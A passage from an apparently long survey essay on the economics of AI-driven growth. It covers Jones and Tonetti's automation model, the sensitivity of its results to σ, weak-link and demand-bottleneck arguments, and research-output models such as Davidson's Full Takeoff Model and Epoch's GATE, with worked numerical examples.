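Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that can't be attributed to the quantity and quality of workers and machines. In private business it grew by 1.2% a year over the period. Automation contributes to this growth mainly after a machine has replaced a worker, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. The switch itself saves almost nothing, since a firm makes it as soon as the machine becomes slightly cheaper than the worker.

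To estimate how much faster, Jones and Tonetti start with labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, which grew by 2.3% a year. Automation contributes to this by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. In the model, that contribution is the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, or 1.7/0.7 = 2.4% a year. This leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at a given task and for all other kinds of progress combined. Capital receives 35% of income, so

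TFP growth = −0.1 + 0.35 × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

For TFP growth to be 1.2%, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

People hardly improved at all in seventy years as measured by TFP, which leaves out the gains from better education. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate without a computer is much better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay today than in 1950.

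The method assumes that the tasks automated next will, on average, use at least as much labour as the other tasks still done by people. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people and hard for machines. If the assumption holds, 3.6 points is a lower bound.

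They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth would have been lost, because the machines, like the island's shirtmakers, would have kept getting better at a shrinking part of the economy. When they freeze automation in 1987 instead, the loss by 2017 is 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and software, and 20% in computer manufacturing.

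The 87% falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, implying that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The headline result has also changed between presentations. In the January version of the paper, freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's share of past economic growth at around half.

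### Why σ = 0.3?

Jones and Tonetti take their value of σ from research on how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Gechert and colleagues pooled many published estimates and argued for a mean of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young found 0.4 to 0.5. These estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when labour becomes expensive. Substitution between tasks must be harder, so the estimates are upper limits for σ. A value of 0.3 is therefore reasonable, but 0.5 is also within most of those limits and would raise the gain from free cognitive work from 19% to 50%.

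Their other evidence is the share of private-sector income that goes to owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. One would expect such a fall if σ is below 1.

The fall in computers' share of income gives little indication of how far σ is below 1. If computing power had grown a thousandfold since 2000 while computers went on doing the same tasks, a σ of 0.3 would have reduced their share to practically nothing. A fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.95. But computers have taken on many new tasks since 2000, which pushes their share back up, so a σ of 0.3 remains possible. The same fall could result from a low σ with a lot of new automation or a higher σ with little.

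### The simulated future

For the simulation, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines much more productive at every task and people slightly more productive. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, so when automation raises output, research spending rises too. The resulting ideas make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. Returns to research are one third, the same as the economy-wide estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite. People become 0.5% more productive each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

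If machines go on improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business, economic growth per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth, which works out to an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year from 2020.

In the January 2026 version by Jones and Tonetti, the gain was 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The later figure of 13% is somewhat lower, but it may still be too high for 2060. If growth rose steadily from 2.0% to 2.5% over 55 years, income would be about 7% above trend in 2060 and would reach 13% above trend only around 2075. Jones showed newer results in May, with gains of 4%, 15% and 38% at three successive dates. In all of these results, growth accelerates slowly.

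In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the slides from May, growth starts at 4.7% and later reaches 13%. The simulation begins in 2020, and the growth it projects for its early years did not happen, so it is better read as a picture of how a break with the past would unfold once it began.

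The very long-run outcome depends on whether any tasks remain for people. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities, shown here for machines that improve at their historical pace.

| Tasks that people do in the long run | Machine owners' share of income | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to 100% | Becomes explosive |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays near 37% | Rises very slowly towards 19% a year |
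| 3% of today's tasks, permanently | Falls to zero | Eventually falls to 0.5% a year |

In the last row, machines become so productive that what they make is almost free, and nearly all spending goes on the few tasks people still do. Growth then depends on how fast people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to stay human for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, and playing professional sport, presumably because audiences want to watch people.

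For the first 75 years the three paths are practically the same. Growth statistics would therefore give almost no warning of which one the economy was on. If machines improve as fast as computers have, the paths separate much sooner, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income means that the model has stopped describing a real economy, which would run out of something first.)

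The 19% in the middle row is sensitive to small changes in one estimate. It comes from a formula for long-run growth, Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth of 1% a year and Φ measures how strongly automation, output and research reinforce one another. Jones and Tonetti calculate that Φ is 0.95. At 0.90 the long-run growth rate would be 9%, and at anything above 1 growth would be explosive. The uncertainty in the automation data alone is larger than these differences in Φ. The slow start is a more reliable result, because growth moves only gradually towards its long-run rate.

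### Weak links in Jones's essay

Jones presented the weak-links argument to a wider audience in an essay in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had worked perfectly.

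American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and several of them automated parts of research, yet none appears to have changed the long-run growth rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them, and AI is the next invention needed to keep it at 2%. Jones takes this possibility seriously, but also thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. The large gains would come only after machines had taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that hold back output.

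*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor, stresses the slow start. It reports the essay's calculation that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced half of all economic inputs by doing all cognitive labour. The ceiling formula gives that result if σ = 0.2. With the March paper's σ of 0.3, the gain would be 35%.

The long record of 2% growth is good evidence that a major invention can transform daily life without raising the growth rate. It is weaker evidence about AI, because no earlier invention could do all of a researcher's job.

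Jones's slides from May apply the same reasoning to individual occupations. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and when a machine does that part well, the rest of their time becomes more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does everything they do. Even the move to self-driving cars has been slow. They competed in a desert race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2005, more than twenty years ago.

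Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the dangers. An attacker has to break only one link, so an AI system that is superhuman at software alone could do great harm by helping someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Can ChatGPT measure automation?

In January, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the key "weak link" in their results. The March version still uses the estimates, though they plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to obtain a margin of error. Repetition would show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent but not whether they are right, because a model that overestimates how mechanised factories are today will probably do so every time.

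These estimates depend heavily on the automation rate. When Jones and Tonetti halve it, their lower bound for how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and their upper bound on other sources of progress rises to 1.1% a year, nearly all of TFP growth. Machines may still have improved much faster than people in that case, but the method could no longer show it. Historians checking even a few industries by hand would add more confidence in the rate than another thousand queries.

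### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model isn't particularly about AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to aim their research at whatever is holding them up. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than the economy improves in general. Growth models that do distinguish them can produce much faster growth. AI may also change the research process, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and estimates of the returns to research based on the past would then be too low.

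The point about incentives is weaker than it looks, because firms have had good reason to automate expensive human work for as long as there have been machines, and the historical automation rate already reflects their efforts. AI could, however, make those efforts more successful.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a third way of doing a task, beside machines and people. Jones and Tonetti's framework can already include them, since a new method of doing a task has the same effect in their equations as a more productive machine. The dispute is about how quickly such methods will arrive and how many tasks they will cover. The scenario based on the computer industry partly addresses this, as it more than doubles the gap between machines and people. But it spreads the improvement over all tasks, so it would not capture an AI system that went from useless to excellent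 at half of them within a few years.

Coey also objects to the model's assumption that machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task. This leaves out people who use AI to do a bottleneck task better while still doing it themselves. If this kind of joint work is common, people will improve faster than 0.5% a year at the tasks that remain, which would raise growth even on the path where some tasks are never automated.

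### What if robots do the remaining tasks?

The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. It attributes nearly all of the model's slow growth to σ, which it says is 0.2 in a later version of the paper, and argues that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around the end of this decade, and that AI will by then be more productive than humans at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's examples matter for growth. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

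The two sides largely agree on the logic, since Jones and Tonetti also find that growth becomes explosive if machines take over every task. The disagreement is about the date, and the case for 2030 rests mainly on extending a trend. METR's measurements show AI systems completing longer and longer tasks on a computer, and Bayesian Investor assumes that physical work will follow. Early results on robot dexterity are encouraging, but robots that can do a task in a laboratory must also become cheap, reliable and numerous before they affect GDP.

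σ would still matter. Bayesian Investor expects other limits after 2030, such as energy, and the same formula applies to those. If energy accounts for 5% of costs, its supply stays fixed and everything else becomes free, output can rise at most 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3. But robots could build more power stations, and output could then grow about as fast as they built them.

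## Arguments that demand will limit growth

Robots could keep building power stations and factories only if somebody wants what the factories would make and can pay for it. Most of the models so far assume such buyers exist. Economists who question that assumption do so for different reasons. People may already have enough of whatever gets cheap, they may prefer a human to a machine, or they may have lost the wages they used to spend.

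### Buying little more of what gets cheap

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases of a good rise when its price falls by one percent. Imagine a country that spends $100 a year, $10 of it on legal advice, until AI cuts the price of advice by 90%. If total spending stays at $100 and the elasticity stays constant, the outcomes are as follows.

| Price elasticity | Quantity of advice | Spending on advice, out of $100 |
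|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | $1.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | $3.20 |
| 1 | 10 times | $10.00 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | $32.00 |

When the elasticity is below 1, advice makes up a smaller share of GDP as it gets cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first 90% price cut raises what the country's $100 can buy by about 15%. A second 90% cut adds 4%, and all later cuts together add 2%. With an elasticity of 1, every 90% cut adds 26%.

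A good's share of spending can also fall because people get richer. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by one percent and prices stay the same. If it is 0.5 for legal advice and incomes double, purchases rise by 41%, and advice falls from 10% of spending to 7% at an unchanged price. If the price also falls by 90% and the price elasticity is 0.5 too, the share falls to 2.2%.

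Artificial light is the standard example. The economist Alex Imas writes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that its real price had fallen by a factor of 40,000 by the 1990s. The economist Luis Garicano, whom Arnold Kling (2025) quotes in *AI and economic growth*, writes that people don't use 40,000 times more light than in 1800, but "maybe 100x". A reader commenting on Imas's essay puts the increase in use per person at about 13,000 times. If Garicano's guess is right, real spending on light has fallen to one four-hundredth of its old level, and if the reader is right, to about a third. Light's share of spending has fallen in either case, but the two figures are too far apart to reveal much about the size of the elasticity. Kling also thinks light is a poor guide to AI, because the electric bulb was never going to raise productivity everywhere.

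Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, extends the argument to whole technologies in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). A 15th-century monastery scribe needed about two years to finish an illuminated manuscript. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were making millions of books a year, and a scribe might well have expected printing to drive economic growth from then on. Printing is now 0.5% of British GDP, and electricity generation is about 2%, though the rest of the economy depends on it. Coyle argues that growth comes from unsolved problems whose solutions people value, and that a problem stops contributing once technology has solved it. If AI makes much cognitive work abundant and cheap, that work's share of the economy should shrink too.

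Coyle's figures show that cheaper electricity would add little to GDP today, but electrification may have added much more while it was happening, since a technology can transform an economy for decades before its share of that economy becomes small. The prediction for AI also requires an elasticity below 1, which Coyle assumes based on the historical pattern but doesn't estimate.

Complements in consumption follow the same arithmetic as complements in production. If σ measures how readily consumers replace one good with another, the CES formula puts a ceiling on the value of what they consume. (In the example of Baumol's cost disease, the islanders wanted equal numbers of shirts and haircuts as a matter of taste.) The causes differ, because a car factory short of gearboxes can't turn its spare engines into cars even if customers want them, whereas a household with enough light could easily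 have more but doesn't want it. An engineer might design a car without a gearbox, but the household will spend more only if somebody offers it something else it wants. A second difference is that doubling every input in the usual production function leaves each input's share of costs unchanged, whereas a household whose income doubles will divide its spending differently even if no price has changed.

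The best reply is that somebody usually does offer something new to buy. Imas mentions air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games, none of which earlier generations knew they wanted, and suggests that advanced AI could add life extension or personalised companions. Also, if people spend all their income, the income elasticities of everything they buy, weighted by share of spending, must average exactly 1. When people have enough of one good, they must therefore spend more of any extra income on others. They can have enough of everything only if they save more or work less.

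The argument also depends on some goods staying expensive. If AI cut every price by 90%, no good would become cheaper relative to the others, and the same money would buy ten times as much. Limited demand for particular goods is therefore a good reason to expect less growth from AI that excels at a few things, but a weaker one if AI can do nearly everything.

### Paying for a person

Some goods would stay expensive even if AI labour became abundant, because customers want a human to provide them. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, yet spectators still follow human championships. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call these "relational goods" and list them as one reason spending may move away from whatever AI automates. Coyle likewise predicts that value will shift towards human relationships and hand-crafted work once machine-made output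 is almost free.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in every standard model of automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. A strong taste for human work could prevent this. If human services are a luxury in the economic sense, with an income elasticity above 1, people will spend a growing share of their income on them as they get richer, even when a machine provides the same service free.

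In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) are unconvinced that a preference for human-made goods will prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in one year. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. The preference for human-made goods is one of nine counterarguments they examine, and they suggest that people who make it may not take seriously the possibility of AI that can flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks. That is a fair answer to the claim that no machine could ever comfort a patient, but it doesn't address customers who agree that the machine is just as good and still want a person.

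Erdil and Besiroglu make a stronger point when they complain that many objections to explosive growth come without numbers. For a rough calculation, suppose that goods people want humans to provide take 10% of spending today, that their supply is fixed, and that σ between them and everything else is 0.5. Suppose also that AI makes the supply of everything else grow by 40% a year. Total growth then starts at about 35% a year and drops below 30% after about three years. After six and a half years it is down to 18%, because human-provided goods now take half of all spending, but output is five times today's. If these goods take 30% of spending at the start, growth never reaches 30% a year.

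A modest preference for human work would therefore allow explosive growth to start but end it fairly soon, and only a widespread preference would prevent it. These results are somewhat too pessimistic, because the supply of human-provided goods could grow. If a tenth of workers provide them now and everyone else joined in, supply could rise tenfold, and the ceiling on output would rise from 10 times today's level to 100 times. However, there wouldn't be demand for all of this extra labour. For example, people who pay to watch the best footballers may not pay to watch the hundred-thousandth best.

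### Losing customers along with workers

The remaining argument is that automation could limit demand by taking away workers' income. In a parable that Imas credits to Tom Cunningham, 100 workers and 10 owners live on an island and eat fish and coconuts. The workers spend all they earn, and each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When somebody invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, since fish are now cheap. Then somebody invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers now earn nothing and buy nothing, so the only remaining demand is for the 200 fish and coconuts the owners want each day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

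Imas turns this into a small model in which firms produce only what they can sell:

Y = a / (1 − c)

Output is Y = a/(1 − c), where a is the spending people do whatever their income and c is the average share of an extra dollar of income that they spend. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If labour receives 60% of income, c is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and if a is 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100. Now suppose AI reduces labour's share to 5% and prices by 30%. Then c falls to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235. If people already have most of what they want, a rises only to 40, and output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

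Most of this fall comes from the assumption that demand barely rises when prices drop by 30%. Keeping output at 100 would require *a* to double to 76.5. If *a* rises by only 2, output starts to fall once labour's share drops below 57%. If *a* rose by half, labour's share could drop to 33% before output fell.

Unspent income also disappears in the model, so Imas adds investment and a limit on how far interest rates can fall. Before AI, investment takes 15% of output. After AI, it would have to take more than half to keep output at 100, but in the extended model output falls to about 37. Imas nonetheless thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy, because that would require nearly all work to disappear, owners to want nothing new and governments to do nothing. A milder version of this scenario could still push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

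*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms may automate even if they can see that they are losing customers as a result. Suppose a worker at one of ten firms earns $100 and spends $90, divided equally among the ten. If the firm replaces the worker with a $60 machine, it saves $40 and loses $9 of sales, while the other nine lose $81 between them. Every firm has the same incentive, and if they all automate and lost sales cut profits nearly one for one, they all end up poorer. The seller of the machine will spend some of the $60, but Falk and Tsoukalas find that such spending by capital owners doesn't remove the distortion.

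Lower wages can also hurt output for the opposite reason, too little saving. In *Robots Are Us* by Benzell and colleagues, as Imas summarises it, the economy's machines are paid for by what young people save from their wages. As software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers and wages fall by 25%. Savings fall too, and the stock of machines shrinks by 65%. National income rises by 7.8% at first but ends 4.2% below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, everyone gains permanently. A collapse in wages could therefore harm growth because owners save too much or because workers save too little, and the two problems have different remedies.

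### The BIS model of a demand bottleneck

In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) describes how large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment and so leaves a smaller consumer market. AI innovation may then earn too little from that market to continue. This shortage of buyers can arise even if no factories are idle and savings are all invested.

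The BIS described the model in June 2026, under an earlier title. Production consists of many tasks, and AI capital can take over a rising share of them. Workers and capital owners are separate groups of households. Firms look ahead and pay for the next innovation only if they expect it to earn back its cost. In simplified form, and with invented numbers, a firm's calculation looks like this:

value of an innovation = sales × profit margin / (interest rate + rate at which profits erode)

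If annual sales are $1 billion, the margin is 10% and the two rates add up to 25%, the innovation is worth $400 million. A firm will develop it if doing so costs $300 million. If the firm expects the market to shrink by 30%, the value falls to $280 million and the firm will not develop it, even though the technology works.

Rungcharoenkitkul sets trend productivity, profit margins and similar quantities to standard estimates. The model gives four futures, depending on how far automation can go and how heavily innovation relies on consumers. The natural rate of interest, or r-star, is the rate that keeps total spending in line with what the economy can produce.

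| Scenario | Growth in output | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Bounded boost | Higher by a constant amount, permanently | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Rises, then falls below its starting level |

Labour's share of income falls towards zero with transformative AI. It falls less in the demand bottleneck, where automation stalls, but still further than in the first two rows. The result differs from that of Falk and Tsoukalas, whose firms automate too much because each ignores the damage to the others. Here the firms see the smaller market coming and automate too little to sustain growth. (Economists had modelled demand as a limit on AI-driven growth before. Gries and Naudé (2021), in *The Race of Man and Machine*, also used two groups of households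 for this purpose.)

A demand bottleneck would at first look like a boom to central banks, with growth and the natural rate of interest both rising. A central bank that took the rise to be permanent could set interest rates too high just as spending weakened. AI would push inflation down if the bottleneck came to dominate, but up if people and firms spent more because they expected higher productivity. The BIS says the direction depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers, how quickly competition erodes those profits and how fast AI products become obsolete, all of which are uncertain. It also recommends investing in skills, energy and digital infrastructure, and using competition policy to keep a few firms from taking most of the gains.

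### Who else could buy the output?

The consumer market can grow even as consumers' share of output falls. If output is 100 and a fifth of it is invested, consumers buy 80. If output doubles and half is invested, they buy 100. Consumer sales would fall below their old level only if investment took more than 60% of the doubled output. The bottleneck appears only if output grows slowly relative to the shift towards investment, or if each new innovation costs more than the last.

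Firms that build data centres and robot factories are customers too, so most of the output of a fast-growing economy could be chips, turbines and robots that firms buy to make more of the same. This answers a reader of *The AI industrial explosion*, a forum post about maximum growth rates, who wonders who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that doubled every month. Full automation would make such heavy investment easier to sustain than it is today because, as Moll and Imas explain, a shortage of workers would no longer reduce the gains from extra machines. Imas's requirement that more than half of output go into investment is therefore more plausible in a fully automated economy than in the present one. In the BIS model too, the bottleneck appears only if innovation relies heavily on consumers.

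Even so, investors normally build because they expect eventual demand for the results, and they can be wrong. The BIS reports that the five largest cloud companies are set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI-related investment in 2025 and 2026, more than their free cash flow can cover. It compares this with British railways in the 1840s and the dot-com boom, when a genuine breakthrough attracted more capital than sales could justify and a recession followed. In an appendix to BIS Bulletin 130, greater AI preparedness generally goes with a fall in consumption relative to GDP, which gives some support to the first step in Rungcharoenkitkul's argument. But consumption also falls relative to GDP in an ordinary investment boom, so this doesn't show that innovation is running out of customers.

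Governments and central banks can also raise spending. In Fornaro and Wolf (2026), *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, automation can cause a slump by shifting income away from workers, but lower interest rates can turn the slump into a boom. They warn that in the short run AI makes it harder to keep both inflation and unemployment low. If interest rates can't fall far enough, a government can give people income directly. Imas favours giving every citizen shares, which they couldn't sell, in a public investment fund. The fund would pay them dividends, as Alaska's does from its oil wealth, and keep up demand without taxing AI companies. Because such remedies exist, a shortage of buyers would last only if governments failed to use them for many years. That could happen, but it makes this argument depend more on politics than on the limits of AI.

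### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas combine the demand arguments with others. They believe that the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. Even so, they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, and Moll has bet money on a related claim. They say double-digit growth requires all of the following assumptions to hold.

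| Assumption | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy | Supply |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Demand and supply |
| Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Demand |
| AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value | Supply |
| AI automates research, and technology advances explosively | Research |

The spending assumption combines limits on demand with limits on supply. People may turn to relational goods because of their tastes, but "messy jobs" that machines can't do and scarce physical inputs limit supply. All three shift spending towards things AI hasn't made cheap, so economic statistics could look much the same whichever was the cause.

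Multiplying the probabilities of several requirements as if they were independent can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Five independent assumptions would all hold 33% of the time if each had an 80% chance of holding, and 3% of the time if each had a 50% chance. The assumptions here aren't independent, because AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate much of research too.

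Rapid growth may not require the research assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate growth in an economy with no technological progress, where investment buys machines and AI workers as productive as the average American. If the computing for one such worker costs $15,000, saving about 20% of income is enough for growth above 30% a year. They leave out the cost of robots and assume that AI can do every job and that everything produced will find a buyer, so their result relies heavily on the other assumptions. But it suggests that the case against double-digit growth rests mainly on slow automation and on where people spend their money.

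### Gains that GDP misses

GDP values goods at what people pay for them, which may be far less than they are worth to the buyer. If AI found a cure that a million patients would each pay $50,000 for, and competition cut the price to $100, sales would come to $100 million and the benefit to $50 billion. Statisticians correct for falling prices, but they need an earlier price to compare with, and a new product doesn't have one. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that we can predict very little from theory alone about how full automation would affect measured growth once new goods are included.

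Moll and Imas likewise accept that GDP may not fully register the gains from AI. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence goes further in an interview in Khanna's *Now you see it, now you don't* (2026), saying that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics but could widen wealth inequality. GDP can also overstate the gains to consumers, since a country that put most of its output into robot factories would report rapid growth before its people had anything more to consume.

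The same disappointing GDP figure could therefore arise because people were well off and had all the light, legal advice and medicine they wanted, or because they had lost their wages and could not pay for these things, though they still wanted them.

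## Growth models that contain both research and output

Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more researchers, chips and laboratories. A model that holds either research or output fixed leaves out one of these effects. Since 2023, economists have built several models that contain both, so each can speed up or hold back the other.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson, who later wrote the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, built an early model of this kind, the Full Takeoff Model. The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy published it in 2023. The model's core, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, is three CES production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines people, capital and AI systems.

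In each step of the simulation, effective training compute (physical computing multiplied by software efficiency) determines what share of tasks AI can do. AI takes over those tasks in production and in hardware and software research, so chips get cheaper, software gets more efficient and output rises. Companies then spend part of the extra output on a larger training run, and AI can do more tasks in the next step.

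Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective training compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. In the model, crossing that gap took about 12 years with rising human investment alone and about five with AI helping. Across 10,000 runs of the model with different assumptions, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of runs ranged from ten months to twelve and a half years.

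For the same runs, the table gives the median doubling time, in years, of each part of the economy as full automation approached.

| Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Computing per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Annual output growth rises from 3.3% to 8.6%, then to 33% and finally to about 170%. Technology improves faster than output grows throughout, but its relative lead shrinks. Software doubles about seven times as fast as output ten years before full automation, and about three and a half times as fast one year before. Over those nine years, the doubling rate rises 30-fold for output, roughly 15-fold for software and 10-fold for chips. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that research would accelerate sharply while output barely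 responded.

Davidson warns that the output figures are probably too high, because firms in the model use AI as soon as it can do a task, whereas real firms would take longer. Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and don't depend on customers trusting AI. Realistic delays would therefore hold back output more than research and widen the gap between them. Some of the starting values are also out of date. Davidson cautiously assumed that human researchers had been doubling software efficiency every two and a half years, but Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that it triples every year.

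The gap is much larger if AI labour becomes unlimited while capital and everything else stay fixed. Davidson assumed that some tasks need machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace, and made a "wild guess" about how much this would matter. Under these assumptions, output would rise about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. The ceiling formula would give these results if ρ were −0.5 in both cases and capital made up 41% of costs in production and 10% in hardware research. In software research, experimental compute plays the role of machines.

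Output therefore falls far behind research if the stock of machines is fixed, but the gap is much smaller if the economy can quickly build more. Davidson set the growth of investment by hand. In the model, spending on AI accelerates once AI can do about 6% of tasks, when people "wake up" to its potential.

### The cost of building quickly

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, calculates investment instead of assuming it. An imaginary planner divides output between current consumption and investment in chips, other machines, hardware research and software research to make people as well off as possible over time. Tasks are complements, so those that AI can't yet do limit how much the others add to output.

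Building quickly costs extra, because suppliers need time to expand. For ordinary machines, the cost is

cost = I + a × I² / (2K)

where I is the value of machines added per year, K is the existing stock, and a is roughly the number of years in which the economy could double the stock without serious strain. If K is 100 and a is 2 years, adding 10 machines' worth in a year costs 11, and adding 100 costs 200. Doubling the stock in a month would cost about 13 times the normal price of the machines. The model has a similar penalty for buying chips.

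In *GATE*, better software immediately makes every installed chip more useful, whereas better chip designs help only when somebody buys the new chips. Investment costs therefore slow the gains from hardware research more than those from software research.

In this model, AI does no research. Progress in chips and software depends on how much the planner spends, and AI raises output only by supplying more workers. The economy also can't run short of buyers, because the planner acts for a single representative household and never leaves factories idle. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain whether automation will stall before it is complete, which reduces investment.

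### A condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add AI labour in general research to the loops in Davidson's earlier model. Progress in one field of research can help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With their estimates, the condition is

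f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has taken over. The subscripts stand for software research (S), hardware research (H), all other research (A) and the production of goods and services (Y).

Following a 1% increase in AI labour around the loop reproduces the weights, if the supply of AI labour is proportional to both the amount of computing and the efficiency of software.

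- If AI does all software research and the returns to research are 1, software eventually becomes 1% more efficient, which adds another 1% to AI labour.
- In hardware research, the returns are about 5, an estimate from the history of computer chips. If AI does all of it, each dollar eventually buys 5% more computing.
- In general research, the returns are about 0.32. The resulting productivity gain also leads firms to install more machines. If labour receives 60% of income, output eventually rises by 0.32/0.6, or 0.53%, and buys that much more computing.
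- If AI does all production work, output eventually rises by 1%, once the stock of machines has caught up.

With partial automation, each effect shrinks in proportion to f. If the total is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

| Tasks AI has taken over | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in every sector | 0.38 | Gains die away |
| 13% in every sector | About 1 | Threshold |
| 20% of hardware research only | 1 | Threshold |
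| All software research only | About 1 | Threshold |
| All software research, 5% in the other sectors | 1.33 | Explosive growth |

At 5% in every sector, a 1% gain in AI labour grows to about 1.6% over later rounds and then stops. At 13%, the gain keeps growing. This threshold is surprisingly low and depends heavily on hardware research, which accounts for two thirds of the total. If the returns to hardware research were 2 instead of 5, the threshold would be 22%.

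The condition cannot be used to predict how soon an explosion would come, so Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With all software research and 5% of the other sectors automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. In reality, something the model leaves out would stop it first. The result is most sensitive to the estimate of returns in software. If those returns were 0.7, the total would be 1.03. If they were 0.5, it would be 0.83, which is too low for an explosion.

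When AI takes over only software research, output growth doesn't change in the simulation. Software progress can speed up, especially as companies buy more chips, but the better software can't affect GDP because no AI system designs chips, does other research or produces goods. This extreme gap between research and output follows directly from the model's assumptions. In practice, a company whose AI could replace its own programmers would probably sell it to banks and chip designers too. Even 5% automation elsewhere makes growth explosive in the simulation, so it matters how much of the software progress would reach other sectors.

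### Experiments, weak links and investment

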